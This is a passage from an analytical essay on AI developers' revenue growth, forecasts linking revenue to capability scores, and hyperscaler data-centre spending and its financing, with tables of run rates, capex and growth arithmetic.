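The second half of the year shows why this helps, because someone following only one of the companies would have seen a boom or a stall, depending on the company and the month. Between the end of July and the end of September, Anthropic's run rate rose only 9%, while OpenAI was growing quickly. Anthropic's then rose 14% in October, but OpenAI's latest figure was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). OpenAI's quarterly performance was also nearly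 20% below its internal projections.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes Anthropic's weak third quarter partly to competition, because customers disliked several of its new models while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that usage is seasonally low in those months, and expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. October's figure fits that expectation, though one month is weak evidence.

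OpenAI and Anthropic earn only part of the AI sector's revenue. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what those two earn together, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Analysts at Exponential View, whom You and Bye cite, estimated that the entire generative AI industry was earning about $175 billion a year in June 2026, roughly twice what the two developers were earning at the time.

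Exponential View had to remove double counting to get that total. Suppose a software firm pays Anthropic $60 to run Claude inside a coding tool, and sells the tool for $100. Adding the two companies' revenue gives $160, but the final customer paid only $100. A similar problem arises when Amazon sells computing power to Anthropic, because Amazon's cloud revenue then includes money that Anthropic may have received from its own customers. A sector total should count only final sales, or subtract what each firm pays the others.

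The two-company series is more useful than the sector total for measuring growth because it needs fewer estimates and goes back further. The sector total is better for judging AI's size relative to the economy.

### The combined series

Epoch AI's database is the main public source for the combined series. It compiles revenue figures from company disclosures and press reports and converts them to annual rates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) gives some of the earlier figures: OpenAI's annualized revenue grew from $5 billion at the start of 2025 to $13 billion that August, and Anthropic's grew from $1 billion to $5 billion in seven months.

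The table shows the two companies' combined run rate. The last row adds Anthropic's $81 billion to OpenAI's $50 billion.

| Date | Combined run rate | Growth since previous row | Annualised growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | – | – |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1-fold | 3.1-fold |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.6-fold | 4.6-fold |
| End of March 2026 | $55 billion | 1.8-fold | about 11-fold |
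| Mid-August 2026 | $105 billion | 1.9-fold | about 6-fold |
| End of October 2026 | $131 billion | 1.2-fold | about 3-fold |

You and Bye calculated annualised growth of 7.5-fold over the first seven and a half months of 2026, faster than in either previous year and from a much higher base. They also saw hints of a slowdown within the year, but cautioned against taking the calculation literally because the dates and amounts are uncertain. The figures since August are stronger evidence of a slowdown, as growth has fallen back to about its 2024 pace. The amounts are far larger than in 2024, however. The $26 billion rise in two and a half months exceeds the two companies' combined run rate for most of 2025.

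The series also mixes accounting methods by adding Anthropic's gross revenue to OpenAI's partly net revenue. The total at the end of September was $121 billion on the companies' own accounting, but would be about $141 billion with the investors' restated figure for OpenAI.

### How the choice of window changes the answer

The annualised growth factor is the ratio of the later figure to the earlier one, raised to the power of 12/m, where m is the number of months between them. Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $81 billion ten months later, a ratio of 9, so its annualised growth factor was 9^(12/10), or about 14. Calculating over other periods gives very different growth factors.

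| What the calculation compares | From | To | Annualised growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run rate, end of 2025 to end of October | $9 billion | $81 billion | 14-fold |
| Run rate, end of July to end of September | $65 billion | $71 billion | 1.7-fold |
| Run rate, end of July to end of October | $65 billion | $81 billion | 2.4-fold |
| Run rate, October alone | $71 billion | $81 billion | 4.9-fold |
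| Booked revenue, second to third quarter | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion | 4.6-fold |
| Booked revenue, third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | $1.4 billion | $17.0 billion | 12-fold |

Annualising growth from a short window magnifies small errors. The October calculation raises a ratio of 1.14 to the twelfth power, so even rounding affects the result. Annualised growth would be 4.1-fold if the true figures were $71.5 billion and $80.5 billion, but 5.7-fold if they were $70.5 billion and $81.5 billion. Holidays, a model launch or one very large customer could have a much bigger effect than rounding.

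Long windows, by contrast, can hide a recent slowdown. The 14-fold figure is correct for 2026 so far, but most of the growth came early in the year. Anthropic's run rate more than tripled in the first three months, to about $30 billion, which is more than 100-fold annualised. It then a little more than doubled over the next four months (about 10-fold annualised) and rose by a quarter over the three months after that (2.4-fold annualised).

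Anthropic's quarterly revenue also shows growth slowing, but with a lag. It grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Even the 47% overstates growth over the summer. A quarterly total reflects the average rate of revenue during the quarter, so the comparison is effectively between mid-May and mid-August, and most of the increase had happened by July.

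Anthropic's growth slowed a great deal during 2026, despite a rebound in October. It is still unclear whether growth will settle near 2-fold or near 5-fold a year. Over three years, 2-fold annual growth would multiply revenue by 8, and 5-fold growth would multiply it by 125. Anthropic warns investors that its run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply.

Part of the slowdown reflects lower prices. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced the increase in revenue between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have grown about 52%, assuming customers would have bought just as much at the old prices. They would probably have bought less, so the true effect was smaller.

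Existing customers account for much of the growth. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year also rose, from more than 950 to more than 11,900. Most of this spending depends on usage, so it can also fall quickly.

### Epoch AI's forecast of the crossover

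Epoch AI also used its revenue data to forecast when Anthropic would overtake OpenAI. It fitted an exponential to each company's run rate, starting when that company first reported $1 billion. On these trends, OpenAI's run rate grew 3.4-fold a year and Anthropic's grew 10-fold. The two trends crossed in August 2026, at about $43 billion, with a 90% interval from February 2026 to April 2027. The interval accounts only for statistical noise in the data, not for the possibility that the trends would change.

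The exponentials explained 98–99% of the variation in the past data, but Epoch found signs that Anthropic's growth had slowed to 7-fold after July 2025. The data moderately favored a model with that slowdown over one without it, by a likelihood ratio of 7 to 1, and including the slowdown moved the crossover to December 2026. According to reports from investors, the companies themselves were budgeting for even slower growth in 2026, about 2.2-fold for OpenAI and 4-fold or less for Anthropic.

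Anthropic caught up with OpenAI around the end of March, when its run rate was about $30 billion of the combined $55 billion, leaving about $25 billion for OpenAI. The simple trend had put the crossover several months too late, and the model with the slowdown had put it later still. Anthropic's growth had accelerated just after the data appeared to show it slowing. The slowdown since July 2026 is much larger than the one Epoch detected, but the evidence for it also covers only a few months.

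The crossover date also depends on accounting. By the companies' own figures, Anthropic led by about $21 billion at the end of September 2026, but restating OpenAI's figure using Anthropic's method makes the two practically level, at $71 billion and almost $70 billion.

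## Judging what revenue growth says about capability

Fast revenue growth shows that customers are buying more AI, but not necessarily that AI is getting better. Sales can rise because new models do work that earlier ones could not, or just because existing abilities come into wider use (diffusion). Growth from new capability can last as long as capability keeps improving, according to You and Bye, whereas growth from diffusion slows markedly after a few years. Growth from new capability matters most for judging takeoff speed, but total revenue doesn't separate it from growth due to diffusion.

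### Thresholds and stacked S-curves

OpenAI's early revenue shows that a new capability can create a market abruptly. GPT-3, the language model it sold before ChatGPT, was a niche product, and OpenAI's revenue was reportedly $28 million in 2022, including ChatGPT's first month. ChatGPT and then GPT-4 took its annualised revenue to $1 billion in 2023. Growth slowed to threefold in 2024. You and Bye think something similar happened in late 2025 with coding agents, which write and test software largely on their own. Around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 that November, these agents became good enough for many more customers to rely on, and Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the next full quarter.

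If revenue is a sum of S-curves, each started by a threshold like these, the total keeps growing at the same rate only if new and much larger markets keep opening. Revenue that triples every year grows roughly tenfold every two years, so starting from about $100 billion in 2026, AI would need markets worth about $1 trillion a year by 2028, $10 trillion by 2030 and $100 trillion by 2032. You and Bye suggest that the next thresholds might be agents that can handle large projects or do white-collar work well beyond coding, but nobody knows how many more thresholds there are.

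Because of thresholds, revenue can also jump after a small gain in capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one capability score. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen in nearly a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue growth varied far more, falling from more than 100-fold in early 2026 to under twofold that summer.

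Diffusion alone could increase revenue a lot. You and Bye imagine that the two developers' combined revenue passes $300 billion within a year and that capabilities then stop improving in August 2027. They think AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry, which implies that revenue could more than triple without further progress. If so, a year of threefold growth is weak evidence of progress unless something else links the sales to new capabilities.

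A breakdown of revenue by model and type of work would help most in judging whether growth reflects better capability. Without one, the public evidence is suggestive at best. The Information attributes OpenAI's rebound in the third quarter of 2026 to demand for its more recent models and its enterprise products. Demand for newer models suggests progress, but enterprise products may only make existing abilities easier for companies to use. The ninefold rise in spending by Anthropic's existing customers is just as ambiguous, because they could be giving Claude harder work or having more of their staff use it for the same work.

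### Six years to the size of the world economy

The two developers' combined revenue is about one-thousandth of the world economy, according to You and Bye. If revenue grows by a factor of g each year, it takes ln(1,000) ÷ ln(g) years to grow a thousandfold.

| Annual growth in revenue | Years to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 17 |
| 2-fold | 10 |
| 3-fold | 6.3 |
| 5-fold | 4.3 |

You and Bye assume that AI revenue triples each year, which would bring it to the size of the world economy in about six years. This is better understood as a limit on how long such growth can last, and You and Bye say it is not really a reasonable forecast. Customers cannot spend more on AI than the world produces, so either growth slows before about 2032 or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy by then. The arithmetic doesn't show which is more likely. But each further year of tripling leaves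 one year less before one of them must happen, which is why You and Bye watch the figure so closely.

Revenue could keep tripling past the six-year limit if AI made the world economy much larger. But the effects would be hard to miss well before the six years were up. On this trend, AI revenue would match the world economy's entire annual growth in less than four years.

The date is also very sensitive to the assumed growth rate. You and Bye's trend reaches $100 trillion in late 2032, about a year later than the AI Futures Project's December 2025 extrapolation does. Although revenue had multiplied in the meantime, You and Bye's date is later because they assume threefold growth instead of 4.1-fold.

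Most companies don't grow at a constant rate. Exponential View's analysts, using data on fast-growing software firms, estimated that growth rates tend to fall by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. If AI revenue started by tripling each year (200% growth) and the growth rate fell by a third with every doubling, revenue would rise about 30-fold in six years, to roughly $3 trillion, and take more than 40 years to rise a thousandfold. From 2024 to mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined growth instead sped up as they got larger. The slowdown since August is the first sign that this pattern of falling growth rates might apply to them.

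### The AI Futures Project's revenue method

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a revenue-based method for forecasting when the Automated Coder, its milestone for fully automated coding, will arrive. The method extrapolates revenue against capability rather than time.

It starts by fitting an exponential function from the ECI to the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. If revenue is R₀ when the score is E₀, then at a score of E it should be

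R = R₀ × 10^((E − E₀)/15).

On this relation, revenue doubles with every 4.5 points. The forecasters next guess how much the leading developer will be earning when the Automated Coder has just arrived. Call that R*. Turning the formula round gives the score at which revenue should reach that level:

E* = E₀ + 15 × log₁₀(R*/R₀).

Finally, they use their model to estimate when AI will reach that score. The model starts with an ECI of 161, which rises by 15 points a year. That pace can slow if developers build data centres more slowly, or quicken if AI speeds up AI research. A straight extrapolation of revenue over time would miss both effects.

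If the ECI rises by 15 points a year, the relation implies that revenue grows tenfold a year, as Anthropic's had for several years. The forecasters expected a slowdown soon, so their median estimates of the current growth rate are 5-fold to 7-fold a year. At those rates, with the ECI still rising by 15 points a year, a tenfold rise in revenue corresponds to an ECI rise of 18 to 21 points.

The table applies the method to Anthropic's run rate of $65 billion at the end of July 2026. The two revenue thresholds are illustrations, not the group's own guesses, and the table assumes constant growth to keep the arithmetic simple.

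| Revenue when the Automated Coder arrives | 10-fold growth | 7-fold growth | 5-fold growth | 2-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Autumn 2027 | End of 2027 | Spring 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| $10 trillion | Autumn 2028 | Early 2029 | Autumn 2029 | Late 2033 |

The threshold is a guess, but at growth rates of 5-fold or more a year, a tenfold error in it moves the date by only 12 to 17 months. At 2-fold growth, which is close to Anthropic's pace between July and October, the same error moves the date by more than three years.

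The forecasters acknowledge several weaknesses in their method. A developer's revenue depends on the share of its computing power that it uses to serve customers, and on its profit margin from serving them. A developer that raises that share from 30% to 60% might double its revenue without improving its models, but it could not double that share again. If it moved chips from customers to research instead, the method would forecast a later date when it should forecast an earlier one.

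Revenue might not be an exponential function of the ECI, even if margins and the use of computing power stay constant. The forecasters also think the revenue that would correspond to an Automated Coder is much less clear than how much such a system would speed up coding, and they give more weight to a method that uses the speed-up.

The ECI has risen almost linearly over time, while revenue has grown roughly exponentially, so revenue will look like an exponential function of the ECI whether or not capability drives it. The relation can only be properly tested when the ECI departs from its usual trend, as it appeared to do in November 2026.

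### Testing the relation on later data

The 15-point figure fits Anthropic's history well. At the start of 2025 its run rate was $1 billion and its best model scored 134.3, according to Epoch AI's data. By the end of July 2026 its run rate was $65 billion and its best score was 162.5, for Claude Fable 5. Its run rate therefore rose tenfold for every 15.6 points its best score gained.

OpenAI's best score rose by about 21 points for each tenfold rise in revenue, compared with 15 points for Anthropic. Between the start of 2025 and August 2026, OpenAI's revenue rose from $5 billion to about $40 billion, while its best score rose from 142.7 to 161.7. Part of Anthropic's steeper revenue growth came from catching up with OpenAI, so the 15-point relation may not hold for a company that already leads.

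In November 2026 Epoch AI's newsletter reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5.2. The trend through June pointed to about 168 for that week, with a 90% range of 164 to 174. Starting from revenue of $65 billion at a score of 161, the relation between score and revenue predicts about $480 billion at 174, or $260 billion to $350 billion under the forecasters' slower growth assumptions. Anthropic's latest run rate, for the end of October, was $81 billion, so these predictions look three to six times too high.

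Most of that gap comes from comparing the wrong figures. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, so the October run rate includes no sales of it. Shortly before that release, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported that Anthropic's best score was 164, for Fable 5.1. That is 1.5 points above Fable 5, which would take revenue from $65 billion to $82 billion, almost exactly the reported figure. The close match is partly luck, because starting from the AI Futures Project's 161 instead of Fable 5's 162.5 would give $103 billion.

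The ECI scale had also moved. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that the scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and that Epoch calculates all the scores together. A model's score can therefore change when Epoch adds new models or test results, even if nobody retests it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in Lee's article and 169 in the November newsletter. On the 15-point relation, those three points correspond to 58% more revenue, even though the model hadn't changed.

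A safer way to measure the improvement is to compare models only within the same set of scores:

- In November, Fable 5.2 was 5 points above GPT-6 Astra.
- In Lee's article, GPT-6 Astra was 4 points above GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.
- In the data from the start of September, GPT-5.6 Sol was 1.4 points below Fable 5.

Fable 5.2 was therefore about 7.6 points better than Fable 5, not the 13 points that the simple comparison with 161 gives. This lowers the predicted revenue to about $210 billion, or to between $145 billion and $175 billion on the slower assumptions. These figures are still rough, partly because Fable 5's score has a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8.

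Customers also take time to adopt a new model. Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025, about five weeks after it released Opus 4.5, and $30 billion three months later. By then it had also released Opus 4.6, which scored 5 points higher, but the relation would have predicted only about $19 billion. Revenue can evidently take months to respond and then rise more than the relation predicts, as it would if coding agents had passed a threshold.

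The end of March 2027 would therefore be a fairer time to judge the relation. If it holds, Anthropic's run rate should be between $145 billion and $210 billion, or higher if the company has released something better than Fable 5.2 by then. If revenue only keeps growing at its July to October pace, the run rate will be about $117 billion. A figure at or below that would count against the relation, unless Anthropic had too few chips to meet demand.

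OpenAI's revenue already looks low for its models' scores. GPT-6 Astra, which was competing with Anthropic's models in the third quarter, scored 4 points above GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's own slope of 21 points per tenfold increase in revenue, that gain should have raised its revenue from about $40 billion to $62 billion, but EconoTimes reports about $50 billion at the end of November. One possible reason is that the general index does not measure what customers most want to buy. Lee gives Astra a record 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. If coding agents bring in much of the money, the software engineering score may predict revenue better than the general index does.

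Each gain in capability may also add less revenue as models improve. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. Once a cheaper model does a job well enough, a better one adds little revenue from that job. Their new benchmark therefore leaves out industries such as government and real estate and focuses on fields such as chip design and cybersecurity, where they expect the best models to matter most.

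Other work is still too hard for even the best models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores. Revenue could therefore fall below the predicted curve for a while and then jump above it if models become good enough to do whole jobs.

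### The sceptics' objection

Some sceptics reject the exercise because they think a trend doesn't help predict the future unless someone can explain what causes it and why that cause will last. In an online debate in May 2026, one cited Jersey Mike's, an American sandwich chain whose revenue grew from $2.68 billion in 2022 to $4.2 billion in 2025, or about 16% a year. At that rate, its revenue would exceed today's US GDP in about 60 years (the sceptic said 30). Yet nobody takes this growth as evidence that the chain will soon develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any intellectual work a person can.

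The sceptic then applied the same reasoning to Anthropic, whose annualised revenue had grown 300-fold in three years, to $30 billion. Six more years at that pace would take it to $2.7 quadrillion, about 24 times world output. Only something like AGI could produce such a figure, so believers treat the trend as a sign that AGI is coming. The sceptic thought it more likely that AGI would not arrive and the trend would stop. Deciding between these views requires a theory of what language models can become, and the forecast would then rest on that theory, with the revenue chart adding little. AI could also earn a great deal without ever becoming general.

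One reply was that there are reasons to extrapolate from AI revenue. Language models seem to become more general as they become more useful, so their revenue is connected to AGI in a way that sandwich sales are not. Most companies also don't keep making dramatic improvements to their product after their first success, so a long run of very fast growth suggests that AI developers keep producing new abilities that people will pay for. The evidence gets stronger as revenue rises. If language models were bringing in $10 trillion a year and still improving quickly, it would be hard to argue that they were nothing like AGI.

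Another participant thought that $1–3 trillion in revenue with strong growth would already be fairly strong evidence. They relied on an AI chatbot's estimates that the world's knowledge work is worth $35 trillion a year and that AI is worth about six times what customers pay for it. On those figures, AI could replace all knowledge work while earning about $6 trillion a year. The estimates are shaky, but AI that is much cheaper than the people it replaces could still do a large share of the world's work while earning a small share of the world's income.

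Past revenue growth cannot show that growth will continue, but revenue can still be evidence about takeoff speed. Christiano's argument for a gradual takeoff, for example, relies only on the level revenue has already reached. Revenue is much weaker evidence about whether progress will continue to AGI, because a series of profitable but limited products would produce the same figures for years.

The debate also produced predictions that people can now check. The sceptic offered to bet that Anthropic's annualised revenue would not reach $125 billion, roughly the figure extrapolation implied, by the end of 2026. It was $81 billion at the end of October and would have to rise by more than half in two months, so the sceptic will probably be right. But the sceptic also cited a leaked internal projection that Anthropic would earn about $150 billion in 2029. The company's run rate is already more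 than half of that, so the projection may have been too low.

### Models that developers do not sell

Revenue depends on the models that customers can use, which may not be the strongest ones. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to all paying users but limited Mythos 5.2, a version without the same safeguards, to vetted groups. Linford describes the two models as twins, so Fable's sales are probably still a reasonable guide to what Anthropic's technology can do.

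Safeguards can make even a public model harder to assess. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that in one set of tests, Fable 5 sent about 8% of the tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Outsiders could not evaluate Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly.

A model that a developer uses only internally is a bigger problem. It brings in no revenue and has no public ECI score, so it is missing from both sides of the AI Futures Project's relation. If capability is rising by 15 points a year, a developer that waits six months before releasing a model is about 7.5 points ahead of what it sells. On the 15-point relation, that gap corresponds to a threefold difference in revenue. If the delay grew longer because developers were using their best models for research, or thought them too dangerous to sell, revenue growth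 could slow even as capability growth sped up.

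## Reading data-centre investment

Companies order data centres in the expectation of future AI revenue, so their capex gives some idea of what well-informed firms expect customers to pay over the next several years, whereas developers' revenue reflects only what customers pay now. Capex is also the best public guide to how much computing power will exist in one to three years. Comparing it with the companies' cash flow gives a rough idea of how long they can keep building.

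It is hard to infer a firm's expectations from its capital spending. A risk-neutral firm would be as willing to invest $100 billion for a certain return of $120 billion as for a one-in-ten chance of $1.2 trillion. Heavy spending could therefore reflect confidence that demand for cloud computing will grow steadily, which is consistent with a gradual takeoff, or a bet on the small chance that AI will automate most work within a few years.

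### The hyperscalers' spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent just over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). That was 22% more than in the second quarter and 84% more than a year earlier.

| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Growth on a year earlier | Forecast for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | 118% | about $220 billion |
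| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | 114% | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about 30% | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | 80% | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | 84% | $720–740 billion |

Microsoft's capex growth depends heavily on whether finance leases are counted. Amazon's and Microsoft's figures include these leases, under which a company pays for equipment over time but treats it as its own. Subtracting the other three companies from Fitzgerald's total gives growth of about 30% for Microsoft with leases included. Its cash spending alone more than doubled from a year earlier, to $39.4 billion, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026).

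The companies' forecasts for 2026 added up to about $640 billion in January. By the end of October they had risen to between $720 billion and $740 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, up from $128 billion in 2025, though D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, notes that this includes robots and satellites as well as data centres.

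The four had spent about $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves $205 billion to $225 billion for the fourth quarter, roughly the same as in the third. But the forecasts of Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft all imply higher spending in the fourth quarter, leaving only about $43 billion for Amazon, little more than half of what it spent in the third. Amazon's forecast covers cash spending and excludes leases, but this explains only a small part of the mismatch. Amazon is more likely to exceed its forecast than to cut spending sharply for a quarter.

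Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 and Alphabet expects a significant increase, but neither has given a figure. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion, an increase of about 37%. Jessica Wachter of the Wharton School and Jonathan Wachter, whose paper is discussed in Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, project $1.09 trillion for the five largest hyperscalers, up 44% from $755 billion in 2026. Both estimates imply growth well below the recent rate of 84%.

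### What the companies have promised to buy

Contracts for future purchases give evidence of investment beyond next year. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and a further $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that had not yet started, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Only some of this will become capex, because the total also covers electricity and video rights.

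Anthropic's commitments are more surprising, given its size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts its purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing capacity and the infrastructure behind it. About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Almost all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. Some of the contracts are take-or-pay, so Anthropic owes the money even if it doesn't use the capacity.

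These figures allow a rough estimate of the revenue Anthropic is planning for. After the first twelve months, it has $380.9 billion to pay over three and a quarter years, or about $117 billion a year. If computing took 60% of its revenue, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $195 billion a year to cover this. That is 2.4 times its run rate in October 2026, so the commitments require substantial growth, but far less than full automation of the economy would bring. The commitments are also a minimum, because a company that hoped for far more revenue would still hesitate to sign contracts that could bankrupt it if growth fell short, and it could buy more capacity later.

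### Counting each dollar once

The figures for capex, commitments and chip sales overlap, as AI companies' revenues do. If Amazon pays Nvidia, the leading AI chip maker, $10 billion for chips, the $10 billion counts as both Amazon's capex and Nvidia's revenue. If Anthropic then agrees to rent those chips, the rent appears in Anthropic's commitments and in Amazon's backlog of signed orders. Adding up these figures would make the boom look several times larger than it is.

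Chip makers' sales are a useful separate check because they include purchases by smaller cloud companies and governments, which the hyperscalers' capex leaves out. Alphabet, itself a hyperscaler, now also sells complete systems built around its own AI chips, and its inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September 2026. Fitzgerald quotes the company as linking extra inventory to these sales. Chips made for sale will appear in the buyers' capex rather than Alphabet's.

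Circular financing is harder to correct for. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it renting the cloud company's data centres. The cloud company reports $10 billion of new revenue, although no outside customer has paid anything. If the developer's valuation then rises, the cloud company also reports a gain on its stake. Amazon's second-quarter 2026 results included $53.4 billion of pre-tax gains, mainly from its investments in Anthropic, which is also a customer. Amazon's net income for the quarter was $62.6 billion. Alphabet's $567.7 billion revenue backlog similarly includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture it partly owns.

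That contract makes up only 3% of Alphabet's backlog, so it matters little by itself. A more serious concern is how much of the demand for cloud providers' services comes from developers that depend on investors' money. Anthropic's customers now pay it tens of billions of dollars a year, so it no longer needs investors to fund most of its computing, but it has made commitments on the assumption that this revenue will keep growing.

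### From dollars to computing power

The amount of computing power bought depends on its price as well as on total spending. If annual capex rises by a factor of S and the price of a given amount of computing power changes by a factor of P, the computing power bought changes by a factor of S ÷ P. If spending rises 84% and prices rise 15%, the factor is 1.84 ÷ 1.15 = 1.6, an increase of 60%. If better chips instead make computing power 25% cheaper, the increase is about 145%.

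Prices of some components are rising. About three quarters of Microsoft's capex in the third quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly processors. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, mentioned higher memory and storage costs as part of that spending. Microsoft did not publish how much of it came from higher prices and how much from larger purchases.

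Servers can be running within months of delivery, but a data centre can take years to plan and build, so spending on buildings is a better sign of capacity two or three years ahead. In the third quarter, Alphabet put about 65% of its technical investment into servers and networking equipment and about 35% into data centres. Some future capacity barely appears in capex. Meta, for example, owns a fifth of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost about $41 billion, and will lease them from 2028 and 2029.

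Late deliveries can lead a company to lower its spending forecast even when it is short of capacity. In October, Microsoft cut its spending forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity it had planned to rent. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Hood said the company still had more demand than it could supply. The spending had moved into the following year, but a reader who saw only the lower forecast might take it as an early sign of a bust.

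### When growth has to slow

If the four hyperscalers' capex started at $730 billion in 2026, the middle of their forecasts, and grew by 80% a year, it would reach $730 billion × 1.8⁴, or about $7.7 trillion, in 2030. The world's total investment, including houses, roads and factories, is about a quarter of its output, or roughly $30 trillion a year. The table assumes that this total grows by 5% a year.

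| Year | World investment | Capex at 80% growth | Share of world investment | Capex at 40% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $30 trillion | $0.7 trillion | 2% | $0.7 trillion |
| 2027 | $32 trillion | $1.3 trillion | 4% | $1.0 trillion |
| 2028 | $33 trillion | $2.4 trillion | 7% | $1.4 trillion |
| 2029 | $35 trillion | $4.3 trillion | 12% | $2.0 trillion |
| 2030 | $36 trillion | $7.7 trillion | 21% | $2.8 trillion |
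| 2033 | $42 trillion | $45 trillion | over 100% | $7.7 trillion |

If the four companies' capex kept growing by 80% a year, it would exceed total world investment in 2033, which is impossible. Such growth becomes implausible by 2029, when their capex would rise by $1.9 trillion while world investment rose by less than $1.7 trillion, so investment in everything else would have to shrink. Capex growth therefore has to slow by about 2029, unless AI has made the world economy grow much faster by then or people save far more of their income.

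A slowdown in capex growth to 40% in 2027 would therefore not be a sign of a bust. If capex kept growing at 40% a year, it would still reach $2.8 trillion in 2030, about 8% of world investment. Capex would need to grow by about 56% a year for the four companies to spend $10 trillion between 2027 and 2030, a total like the one Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel discussed.

### Paying for the build-out

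Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for their data centres out of the cash their businesses generated. Free cash flow is the amount of that cash left after capex. The four companies' combined free cash flow was $62 billion over the twelve months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative for every company except Microsoft.

Amazon generated $168.3 billion of operating cash in those twelve months and still had an outflow of $42.4 billion after capex (Amazon, 2026). Alphabet's third-quarter capex was 121% of its operating cash flow (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). It borrowed $28.7 billion by issuing notes, sold $12.4 billion of new shares and bought back no shares. Part of the shortfall was temporary, because changes in working capital, including inventory and taxes,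 used $17.4 billion, almost twice Alphabet's negative free cash flow of $9.1 billion.

Reported profits can also be a misleading guide to what AI costs. Companies spread the cost of equipment over its expected life, as depreciation, so a surge in capex takes years to reach profits in full. Alphabet's capex in the quarter was $51.4 billion, up 114% on the year, while its depreciation was only $8.4 billion, up 49%, so much of the cost has yet to be deducted from its profits.

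A fall in profit may have nothing to do with AI, either. Meta (2026) reported that its operating margin fell from 40% to 20%. 杨 (2026) reports in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* that the quarter included a $9.9 billion charge for a legal settlement with US states. Without it, the margin would have been about 35%, so the settlement accounts for roughly three quarters of the fall.

If capex rises from $730 billion in 2026 to $1 trillion in 2027, the additional $270 billion will be more than four times the companies' combined free cash flow over the past year. Their operating cash flow would have to grow by more than $200 billion to cover it, or they would need to borrow, sell shares or use up savings. They are still very profitable, so they can probably finance $1 trillion in 2027. But only outside investors could supply most of the $7.7 trillion implied by the 80% trend.

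Those investors are already uneasy. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after its results, the worst day in its history, and Amazon's fell about 7% after its own results. Chittum attributes Alphabet's fall partly to slower growth in search advertising, so capex doesn't fully explain it. Microsoft was also spending heavily, but its shares rose after its cloud business grew faster than analysts expected.

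Some obligations would become visible only in a bust. Alphabet has agreed to stand behind $98.5 billion of obligations that other firms have taken on for power equipment and data centres. If a tenant could not pay its rent, for example, Alphabet would have to. If AI demand collapsed, many of these payments could come due while Alphabet's own cloud revenue was falling.

### The revenue that would repay a year's spending

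Repayment depends on how long the equipment lasts, what return investors want and how much of each dollar of revenue is left after running costs. Suppose the $730 billion of 2026 capex is split like Alphabet's technical investment, with 65% ($474.5 billion) going on servers and 35% ($255.5 billion) on buildings. Alphabet gives servers a useful life of six years and data centres between seven and 40. Suppose also that servers last six years, buildings last 20 and investors want a 10% annual return.

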